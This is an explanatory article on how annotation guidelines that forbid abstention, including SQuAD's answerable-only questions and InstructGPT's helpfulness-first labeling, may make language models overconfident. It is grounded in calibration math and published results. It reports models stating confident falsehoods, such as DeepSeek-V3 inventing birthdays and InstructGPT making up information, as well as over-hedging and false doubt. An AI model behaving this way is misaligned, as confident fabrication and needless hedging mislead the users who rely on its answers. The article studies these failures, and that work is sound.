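# Annotation guidelines that forbid abstention and their effect on model overconfidence

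## How instructions to annotators reach a model

An annotation guideline is the written instructions that a company or research group gives to the people who write, rate or label data for a language model. These annotators may be crowd workers, long-term contractors or subject specialists. The guideline covers what makes an answer good, how long it should be, and how to rate two answers that look alike. It may also cover what to do when the annotator doesn't know the right answer. Some guidelines allow a skip button or an "unsure" option in that case, while others require an answer.

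Language models often answer even when they lack the relevant fact, and may then produce a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Overconfidence means confidence that exceeds accuracy, and it includes giving an unhedged answer when the model is likely to be wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 did here. Whether rules against abstaining contribute to overconfidence depends on how the annotations are processed and used in training.

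Two studies, neither about abstention, show that the design of an annotation task can affect the resulting model, though unevenly. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a task in which people labeled text as hate speech or offensive language, then trained a copy of BERT, a small language model from Google, on the labels from each version. The share of text marked as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the models' performance and predictions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) studied patterns that passed from the instructions into the examples annotators wrote. Across seven datasets, the smaller models averaged 56.4 on test examples containing such patterns and 52.4 on the rest. The larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4 across six datasets, and on three of the six they scored higher on the examples without the patterns.

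### One question, three routes

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Annotation guidelines matter mostly afterwards, when developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used two kinds of human data, demonstrations and comparisons, to train InstructGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers both, as well as scoring against an answer key.

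Suppose an annotator is asked what year the public library in Marlow Creek opened. Marlow Creek is an invented example of a place too obscure to have left many records. The annotator searches and finds nothing, but a guideline requires an answer.

If the task is to write a demonstration, an answer for the model to imitate, the annotator guesses and types "It opened in 1911." Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the demonstration more probable, given the question and the words before it. The form of the answer may matter much more than the date, since few users will ever ask about Marlow Creek. After thousands of demonstrations that answer questions about obscure dates with a year, the model will tend to produce a year whether or not pretraining gave it any basis for one. If the guideline had accepted "I don't know" as a demonstration, the same procedure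 would have made those words more probable instead.

In a comparison the annotator writes nothing. The screen shows two answers from the model, perhaps "It opened in 1911" and "I don't know when it opened," and the annotator picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts human preference. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

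$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability P depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model gives "It opened in 1911" a score of 1.5 and "I don't know" a score of 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the formula yields 0.75, so three in four annotators are expected to pick the year. Training adjusts the scores to fit the picks annotators actually made by lowering the loss $-\log P$ of those picks. A 75-to-25 split therefore pushes the difference toward about 1.1, and an even split pushes it toward zero.

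That arithmetic shows that a forced choice, a response scale with no tie, "unsure" or "both are wrong" option, does harm when annotators who cannot tell which answer is right tend to guess the same way. If they flip a coin, their picks cancel out and the reward model learns no preference from them. If they lean toward the answer that sounds more assured, even by 60 to 40, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.4 in favor of sounding assured.

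The reward model then replaces the annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from its fine-tuned starting point. Because nobody needs to read the individual answers at this stage, a slight bias among annotators can affect answers to far more questions than they ever saw.

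The most direct route is the answer key. The annotator supplies the reference answer to a question, and a program checks the model's output against it. In the simplest scheme, which Lambert describes, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If the correct answer is "1911", both "1912" and "I don't know" earn 0. Developers can use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model directly, or only as a test. A test doesn't change the model's parameters, but a developer who picks the version with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses.

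### Two kinds of abstention

An annotator abstains by declining to judge, which can mean skipping the task, marking a tie or choosing "unsure." A model abstains by declining to answer, for example with "I don't know." A rule about one kind of abstention does not necessarily apply to the other.

The library question shows that letting annotators skip a question is different from letting the model decline to answer it. Suppose a guideline lets annotators skip any question outside their expertise but requires every demonstration they write to contain a definite answer. If the annotator skips the Marlow Creek question, no false date enters the data, but neither does an example of "I don't know", so the model learns only from examples in which the question is answered. Now suppose a guideline doesn't allow skipping, but its rating scale gives full marks to an honest "I don't know" when the facts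 are out of reach. The annotator must rate the answer even if they are uncomfortable doing so, and the model can still earn a high score for declining.

Letting annotators skip items freely therefore doesn't protect a model against overconfidence, nor does restricting skips prove that the model is overconfident. The rules differ in which kind of abstention they restrict and which stage of training they affect.

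| Kind of rule | What it requires | Abstention it restricts | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory answer | Every question gets a definite answer | Model | Demonstration, answer key |
| No skipping | The annotator completes every task | Annotator | Demonstration, comparison |
| Forced choice | The annotator names a winner | Annotator | Comparison |
| Length target | Answers should be full or detailed | Model, indirectly, because "I don't know" is short | Demonstration, comparison |
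| Rule against evasive or refusing answers | Such answers get low marks | Model | Ratings, comparison |

A rating scale can force annotators to choose even when the written instructions don't mention ties. Lambert points out that a scale with an even number of steps has no midpoint, so an annotator cannot record a tie. A rule that requires an answer still allows hedges, which signal doubt while giving an answer, as in "I think it was 1911." But an annotator who considers hedges evasive may treat them as disallowed even though no rule forbids them.

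### Calibration and overconfidence

Showing that a rule made a model overconfident requires measuring both the model's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration is how closely the two match. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

The common summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ answers:

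$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take an invented model that answers 100 questions, and five bins of equal width, of which the lowest two stay empty.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
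| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13. The bins show that this model is overconfident, most of all where its confidence is highest. The ECE alone can't show this because the formula discards the sign of each gap, so a model that was right more often than its confidence implied could also score 0.13.

Researchers must also choose where to read a language model's confidence from. One option is the probabilities the model computes internally. These are easy to extract on a multiple-choice question, since the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on such questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The charts compare the model before and after an entire stage of training, so they cannot show which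 part of that stage caused the change, let alone which instruction to annotators.

Users mostly see words instead of probabilities. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how people interpret those words. They gave 25 participants questions about little-known capital cities, along with the opening of an answer from an imaginary AI agent, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and nearly as often when it made a plain statement. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People thus read a plain statement such as "It opened in 1911" as a confident claim.

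By that standard, recent models are overconfident in most of their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but a hedge was only a weak sign of error, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong and so were 40.2% of unhedged ones. As a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, the wording scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models hedged wrong answers about as often when the question left out necessary context as when it was complete.

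A model's wording can be overconfident even when its probabilities are well calibrated. A model that gives 1911 a probability of 0.3, and is right in 30% of such cases, has perfectly calibrated probabilities. If it then writes "It opened in 1911" with no qualification, its wording is overconfident, but an ECE computed from the probabilities will not reflect this. A rule against hedging could therefore make a model's wording overconfident without affecting the calibration of its probabilities.

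### When answering pays

Whether a guess is worth making depends on the price of an error. Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and takes away $L$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Abstaining brings 0, so answering pays when $p - (1-p)L > 0$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(1+L) > L$, and therefore

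$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Answering scores better than abstaining when the probability of being right is higher than this threshold. The table gives the threshold for three penalties, along with the expected score of an answer at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold | Score at $p=0.3$ | Score at $p=0.6$ | Score at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
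| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

With no penalty, any answer that has some chance of being right beats "I don't know," and this is exactly the position of a model facing the simple answer key. Kalai and colleagues state the relation the other way round. They choose a threshold $t$, set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$, and propose printing both in the instructions for each question, much as some national exams tell candidates what a wrong answer will cost. (Their preprint lists a penalty of 2 beside the threshold of 0.75. Their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

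Annotation guidelines rarely assign points, but a rating scale can have the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$, and abstaining earns $a$, then answering has the higher expected score only when confidence exceeds $(a+L)/(1+L)$. With partial credit of 0.3 for "I don't know" and no penalty for errors, abstaining scores better on average when confidence is below 0.3. If errors still carry no penalty but raters mark "I don't know" half a point below a wrong answer, then $a$ is −0.5, the threshold falls below zero, and even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher than "I don't know."

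High thresholds risk over-refusal, which means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. At $L=3$, a model that is 70% sure of an answer does best to abstain, even though the answer would be right seven times in ten. The formula also describes only what a scoring rule rewards. A model can follow it only as far as it has learned in training to tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

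### What the evidence has to establish

Three questions decide how much any particular case can prove about these rules:

- What did the rule say?
- Did data produced under the rule train a model?
- What did anyone measure?

The exact wording of the rule matters because bans on skipping, ties and "I don't know" have different consequences, and secondhand accounts tend to blur them. Even an exact quotation doesn't show that the guidelines affected training, since they may have been used only to test a finished model or to produce data that developers later discarded. For commercial models, evidence of this link is often missing. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as opaque and notes that outsiders cannot check whether a model's behavior matches the instructions its annotators received.

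A study may also measure only annotators' choices or reward-model scores, without training the model that would produce the answers. An overconfident model is not by itself evidence against a guideline, because overconfidence has other sources. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining alone generates errors. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Guo and colleagues found that an image classifier's confidence was well above its accuracy, and linked such miscalibration to the network's size and training.

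The cleanest test would be to train two copies of the same pretrained model on data that differ only in whether the guidelines forbade annotators to abstain, then compare how often each copy answers, abstains and errs. All three counts are necessary because a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors.

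## SQuAD, a question set in which every question had an answer

An early and well-documented case comes from reading comprehension, a task in which a system answers questions about a passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 question-answer pairs about 536 Wikipedia articles. Earlier datasets were either too small to train neural networks or made up of artificial fill-in-the-blank questions. The dataset, which later papers call SQuAD 1.1, became one of the field's most widely used tests.

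Crowdworkers wrote both the questions and the answers. A worker read one paragraph, typed up to five questions about it, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text, or span, that answered each one. The on-screen instructions suggested about four minutes per paragraph and included the line "do your best to ask 5." Workers earned $9 an hour. Every question had to come with a highlighted answer. No rule forbade "I don't know", and none was needed, because workers chose their own questions and had the answers in front of them. Highlighted answers also made scoring easy, since a program can compare two spans more reliably than two free-form answers.

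Annotators could abstain at a later stage. At least two more workers answered each question in the development and test sets, with instructions to leave a question blank if no span answered it. At least one worker did so for 2.6% of these questions, but the blanks were never turned into examples of abstention for a model. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) count zero unanswerable questions in SQuAD 1.1, including its 87,599 training questions. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey of the field, calls the existence of an answer in the passage a "latent hypothesis" behind such tasks.

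### Why the system always picks a span

One SQuAD paragraph, from the article on the Endangered Species Act, lists older conservation measures: the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph answers the question "What did the 1937 treaty prohibit?" (an invented example). It never names the treaty, so it doesn't answer "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", which a crowdworker wrote for the dataset's second version.

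A typical system of the period gave each word in the paragraph a score for being the start of the answer, and another for being the end. It then turned the scores into probabilities. If word $i$ has the start score $s_i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1 across the words in the paragraph, so none is left for "the answer isn't here." Training raises the probability of the start and end of the span the annotator highlighted. Given a new question, the system outputs the span with the highest combined score.

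The table applies the formula to the two treaty questions. The scores are invented, and for simplicity each of three candidate spans gets a single score.

| Candidate span | Score for "prohibit" question | Probability | Score for "name" question | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hunting of right and gray whales | 6 | 0.96 | −2 | 0.01 |
| Bald Eagle Protection Act | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Migratory Bird Conservation Act | 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.27 |

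Asked for the treaty's name, the system replies "Bald Eagle Protection Act" with a probability of 0.72. The winning score is only 2, compared with 6 for the answerable question, but a low score is not a reliable warning, as Clark and Gardner (2017) explain in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores of 2, 6 and 5 for the "name" question would give exactly the same probabilities as −2, 2 and 1. Training therefore gives the system no reason to keep its scores comparable from one paragraph to the next.

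The training data also encourage shortcuts. If the paragraph is certain to contain an answer, a system asked for the name of a treaty can do well by finding something that looks like the name of a law, without checking that the text links the name to the treaty. Clark and Gardner give an example of this kind of error. For "Who was Warsz?", their system was more confident in "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", which it took from a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw, than in the correct answer, "nobleman".

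Clark and Gardner tested the system by giving it several paragraphs from the same article and keeping its most confident answer. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer and runs from 0 to 100. When the system had trained only on paragraphs containing answers, its score began to drop once it received more than two paragraphs. Clark and Gardner then added paragraphs without answers to the training data and used a single probability distribution over the spans in all the paragraphs sampled from an article. The new version reached 72.4 F1 with 15 paragraphs. On the ordinary task, where the system receives the right paragraph, it scored 80.2, down from 80.8 before the change.

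This is fairly close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that the system learned to always answer because question writers had been required to write answerable questions. But Clark and Gardner changed the training objective as well as the data, and they tested whether the system scored the right paragraph above the others, not whether it could decline to answer.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead shortened the question, repeatedly deleting the word that mattered least to the system's prediction for as long as the answer stayed the same. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to the single word "did." The system still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across SQuAD as a whole, confidence fell, but only slightly, even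 though the shortened questions averaged just 2.3 words and people scored 31.7 F1 on them, compared with 80.6 on the full ones.

Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to training that never taught the system to lower its confidence on meaningless input. When they added training that rewarded uncertainty on the shortened questions, the average length to which a question could be cut without changing the answer rose to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Models for two other tasks, one involving images, behaved similarly, so SQuAD's guaranteed answers can't be the only cause.

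### Adding questions without answers

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang paid crowdworkers $10.50 an hour to write questions that the paragraph alone could not answer, nearly the opposite of the original task. The instructions, headed "Ask Impossible Reading Comprehension Questions", called for questions about the same people, places or things as the paragraph. Workers also had to highlight a phrase that looked like a plausible answer but was wrong. The tutorial took a question about how the United Nations Development Programme defines decentralization and replaced the Programme with "the local government", which the paragraph mentions without giving its definition.

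The decoys kept systems from detecting unanswerable questions just by checking whether the paragraph contained the right kind of answer. Without them, a system asked which company opened in 1992 could tell that the answer was missing if the paragraph mentioned no company. Workers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions, which make up a third of the training set and about half of the test set. The researchers checked a sample of 100 and judged 93 to be unanswerable.

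On unanswerable questions, abstaining earns full marks and any answer earns zero. A system that always abstains scores 48.9 F1 on the test set, and one that always answers can't score above 51.1, even if it gets every answerable question right. The strongest system in the 2018 experiments was a version of Clark and Gardner's system with better word representations.

| F1 on the test set | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
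|---|---|---|
| Strongest system tested | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Humans | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Gap | 5.4 | 23.2 |

The researchers had retrained the system on SQuAD 2.0 and given it a way to abstain, so a habit learned from SQuAD 1.1 does not explain the fall from 85.8 to 66.3. Even with tens of thousands of examples to learn from, the system had trouble recognizing when a question had no answer. When it wrongly answered an unanswerable question, it gave exactly the highlighted decoy 55% of the time, and humans who made the same mistake gave it 46% of the time.

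Later systems closed the gap with humans within a year. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the model of that name, treats "no answer" as one more candidate, located at a special marker before the text. The model answers only if its best span outscores that candidate by a margin chosen to maximize F1 on the development set. With this addition, it reached an F1 of 83.1. The first entry on Stanford's public leaderboard to beat the human score on both F1 and exact matches is dated March 20, 2019. That entry, from a joint laboratory of HIT and iFLYTEK, combined BERT-based models and had an F1 of 89.47, against 89.45 for humans. By June 2021 the top entry had reached 93.2.

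Even a perfect score on SQuAD 2.0 would not show that a system abstains when it is unsure, because the benchmark rewards abstaining only when the paragraph lacks an answer, not when the system struggles to find one. Let $u$ be the probability that the paragraph has no answer, and $q$ the expected share of credit for the system's best span if the paragraph has an answer. Answering then scores $(1-u)q$ on average and abstaining scores $u$. With $u=0.1$ and $q=0.2$, answering scores 0.18 and abstaining 0.10, so guessing scores better on average even though the guess will probably be wrong.

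The systems also differed greatly from chat models. They copied spans from a supplied text, and the larger BERT had only 340 million parameters. A system built for SQuAD 1.1 could not decline to answer, whereas a chat model can always write "I don't know", a phrase that appears in its pretraining data. We therefore can't infer from SQuAD how strongly a similar gap in training data would affect a chat model, for example if its reinforcement learning used only answerable questions.

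### Questions from people who needed answers

SQuAD's designers decided how many unanswerable questions to include. When people ask questions they don't already know the answer to, some go unanswered without anyone planning it. *Natural Questions*, a 2019 Google dataset by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, used real search queries of eight words or more. If a query was a clear factual question, the annotator looked for the answer on a Wikipedia page from the top search results. The annotator selected a passage with all the necessary information or marked "no answer."

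Annotators found such a passage for 49% of the examples and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. The researchers kept the other 51% in the dataset because they regarded deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task. They also criticized SQuAD 2.0, arguing that a system needs little reasoning to spot questions written to be unanswerable.

The 51% overstates how often a sensible question was paired with a page that lacked the answer. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) notes that annotators rejected 14% of the questions as bad, which leaves about 37% that were good questions without a marked passage. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 of the unanswerable items and found that 20 were not questions, such as a search for a Mariah Carey tour. Some pages contained the answer but spread it over several paragraphs, and the instructions counted these as "no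 answer."

Letting annotators label a question as having no answer did not guarantee that those labels would help in training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues adapted Clark and Gardner's system to the dataset and tried adding special passages to represent a missing answer, but they got better results by training only on questions with answers and then discarding low-scoring predictions. In another system, they gave the "no answer" examples a different weight because such a label carries less information than the location of an answer.

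For *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected 31,173 questions that blind people had asked about pictures they took with their phones. The users could not check whether a picture was sharp or showed the right object, so some questions could not be answered from the picture. Ten crowdworkers answered each question and were told to write "Unsuitable Image" if the picture was too poor and "Unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of the workers chose one of these labels.

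Gurari and colleagues also tested three models trained on VQA 2.0, a dataset whose questions came from people who could see the pictures. On unanswerable VizWiz questions, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.07 out of 1. After training on VizWiz, the same designs scored between 0.77 and 0.81, a much larger gain than on any other type of question. The original models failed partly because they had no "unanswerable" option and could choose only among the 3,000 most common answers in VQA 2.0. The new scores cover only unanswerable questions, so they don't show how often the retrained models wrongly declined to answer other questions. Telling the two kinds of question apart remained difficult, and the best classifier for the task reached an average precision of 71.7 out of 100.

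## OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT labelers

Whether a chat model writes "I don't know" depends partly on what its developers asked annotators to write and to prefer. OpenAI published some of its instructions to the annotators, whom it calls labelers, for InstructGPT, which became the default model for outside developers in January 2022. The published instructions don't forbid abstention, but they are relevant here because labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness when producing training data.

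Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test checked how closely candidates agreed with the researchers about sensitive content and which answers were better, and how well they wrote answers to sensitive requests. None of the listed criteria specifically covered checking facts or admitting ignorance.

The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to about 33,000. OpenAI used this data to train GPT-3, which until then had learned only to predict text. Most of the work had little to do with recalling facts. Open-ended factual questions made up 12.4% of the customer prompts, while requests to generate text, such as stories or advertisements, made up 45.6%.

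### Two orders of priority

The long excerpt in the paper's appendix comes from the final evaluations, in which labelers judged finished models. For most tasks, OpenAI told them to treat truthfulness and harmlessness as more important than helpfulness. But they were to rate an answer higher if it was much more helpful than the other, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

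The order was reversed while labelers were producing training data. The paper only summarizes the instructions for that stage, which changed during the project. Labelers also received guidance outside the written rules. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post announcing the models, mentions feedback on specific examples and informal conversations.

Ouyang and colleagues say they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation because "this is what we really care about." They say doing the same in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. Their example of a conflict is a user who asks for something potentially harmful. The decisions they discuss concern refusals, namely how much risk each application can tolerate and how to keep a model from refusing innocuous requests. They don't discuss a user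 who asks for a fact that neither the labeler nor the model knows.

### Skipping, ties and requests for clarification

One of the two ways labelers could abstain was to skip a prompt, which OpenAI asked them to do when the task was very unclear. That instruction would not obviously cover the invented question about the library in Marlow Creek, where the task is clear and only the answer is missing.

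Labelers saw between four and nine answers to a prompt, scored each one from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. The evaluation instructions also called for a tie when two answers were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, and the labeler could not tell which was more likely to cause harm.

However, OpenAI dropped ties before training the reward model. Suppose that, for a question about a library, a labeler ties "It opened in 1911" with "I don't know when it opened." Counting the tie as half a win for each answer would have pushed their scores together, but a dropped tie has no effect on the scores. If labelers preferred definite answers when comparing responses to other questions, the reward model may also score the 1911 answer higher, even though the labeler had no preference.

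The evaluation instructions list examples of helpful model behavior, including asking for clarification when a request is too confusing. They define helpfulness as following the user's intention and helping to solve the task, so declining to answer can be helpful when the user has asked for it. In one of the paper's illustrative prompts, a customer does this by describing a question-answering bot that replies "Unknown" to nonsense, trick questions and questions with no clear answer.

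### False doubt and honest doubt

According to one line in the excerpt, a model asked "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should refute the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear." The line is about correcting false premises, although it looks at first like a rule against expressing doubt.

Clinton has never served time in prison, a fact that is well established and easy to check. The reply "It's not totally clear" falsely treats the reason for her imprisonment as uncertain, which implies that she was imprisoned. OpenAI accordingly placed the example under truthfulness, in an item about misleading information.

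The question about when the Marlow Creek library opened has a reasonable premise, but the records are missing. "I don't know when it opened" is therefore an accurate answer, and the excerpt contains no instruction to mark it down. A labeler in a hurry could still have concluded more broadly that vague answers are bad.

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, offering several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that this came partly from their instruction to labelers to "reward epistemic humility." Labelers may have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may then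 have learned to score those answers higher.

InstructGPT also expressed the kind of false doubt that the Clinton example warns against. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that there was "no clear answer" and described theories held by "some experts." The researchers suspected that the cause was a shortage of training prompts with false premises. They chose both examples to illustrate mistakes, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes were.

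### Made-up facts

To measure made-up information, labelers checked answers to closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text. They marked whether each answer included anything the text did not support. This is easier than checking an obscure date because the labeler has the text at hand.

The paper reports that GPT-3 made up information in 41% of such answers and InstructGPT in 21%. A table in the blog post also includes the supervised model, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations but not with RLHF. OpenAI's published figures combine models of different sizes.

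| Result | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information, closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 but more than twice as often as the supervised model, which is why people can cite the same experiment for opposite conclusions about RLHF. The post reports a lower rate for InstructGPT (17.2%) than the paper does (21%), but both figures fall between those of the other two models.

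The second row of the table shows that InstructGPT scored about twice as high as the supervised model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. RLHF was thus associated with better answers on this test but more invention on another.

Neither test counts abstentions. The labelers' form had boxes for made-up information, harmful advice and expressions of opinion, among other things, but none for refusals to answer or expressions of doubt. So we can't tell whether the supervised model's 7.8% reflects accurate answers or answers with less content.

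Some of the paper's other tests rewarded abstention. One used QuAC, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and told the models to answer "I don't know" if the passage lacked the information. The largest supervised model scored 45.2 F1 without worked examples. After RLHF, the score fell to 34.5, or to 41.6 for InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning also included ordinary pretraining text. InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD 2.0. These declines could mean that the models abstained less often, but F1 also falls when a model words a correct answer differently from the reference, and the researchers did not separate these two causes.

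### Telling the model to say "I have no comment"

The TruthfulQA experiments come closer to measuring abstention, because the researchers also tried instructing the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was "completely certain of the answer." Taken literally, this sets a confidence threshold of 1, so a model that follows it should decline to answer nearly every question.

Language models graded each answer on whether it was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so subtracting the share of answers that were both true and informative from the share that were true gives a rough measure of abstention. The table shows the result for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. Their prompts included six sample questions with answers.

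| Model | "No comment" instruction | True and informative | True but uninformative | Not true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-3 | Yes | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| Supervised model | No | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| Supervised model | Yes | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| RLHF without pretraining text | No | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| RLHF without pretraining text | Yes | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
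| InstructGPT | No | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| InstructGPT | Yes | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

The two RLHF models almost never gave a true but uninformative answer without the instruction, but did so for about a third of the questions with it. The supervised model did so for about a quarter without the instruction. Training that prioritized helpfulness had therefore not removed the RLHF models' ability to decline to answer.

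Ouyang and colleagues say that under the instruction, their RLHF models err toward true but uninformative answers instead of confidently stating falsehoods. That fits the version without pretraining text, whose untrue answers fell from 24.5% to 5.6%. InstructGPT gave more uninformative answers but also more untrue ones. With the instruction but not the sample questions, only 18.5% of its answers were untrue, so the result depended heavily on the form of the prompt.

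The automatic grading also overstated the RLHF models' gains. The paper's acknowledgements thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the creators of TruthfulQA, for pointing this out. When people graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small but statistically significant.

### Did putting helpfulness first cause the invention?

A labeler who ranks helpfulness first may prefer "It opened in 1911" to "I don't know", because the first answer at least addresses the question. RLHF could then train the model to favor such answers more generally. If so, made-up information should increase, as it did, from 7.8% in the supervised model to 17.2% in InstructGPT.

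But labelers wrote the demonstrations under the same order of priorities, and the model trained on them made up far less than GPT-3 did. Putting helpfulness first therefore coincided with a large fall in invention and then a smaller rise. GPT-3's 41.4% rate can't have come from these labelers, since GPT-3 had not been trained on their work.

The order of priorities matters only when a labeler notices a conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness. If the labeler knows that the library opened in 1924, "It opened in 1911" is neither truthful nor helpful, and "I don't know" should rank higher under either order. If the labeler can't check the date, the 1911 answer may look both helpful and true, and it then ranks higher under either order. The order affects the ranking mainly when a labeler suspects that part of an answer is false but still finds the answer useful. A long summary with one unsupported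 detail is a likely example, and such cases would turn up in closed-domain tasks.

Other differences between the two models could explain the rise. RLHF added tens of thousands of prompts and a different training method. The supervised model had learned from mostly short demonstrations, which leave little room for invented detail. Lin, Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that the usual process of turning a pretrained model into an assistant often makes it state more falsehoods. They found causes in both the supervised and reinforcement learning stages, including supervised training on facts unfamiliar to the model. John Schulman, a coauthor of the InstructGPT paper, has made a similar argument about demonstrations.

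To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have needed two groups of labelers to rank the same answers, one putting helpfulness first and the other truthfulness, and then to train a model on each set of rankings. It trained no model on rankings that put truthfulness first. Labelers were told to put truthfulness first in the final evaluation, but their judgments show what they thought of the finished models, not how a model trained on such judgments would have behaved. Even under these stricter instructions, they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest supervised model about 73% of the time, so on most prompts its other advantages outweighed any penalty for making more things up.

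### The Model Spec's ranking of outcomes

OpenAI later published a more explicit position on doubt in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking places an invented date for the library below "I don't know", however helpful the date looks. The InstructGPT excerpt has no comparable list, so labelers had to infer the same preference from general rules about helpfulness and truth.

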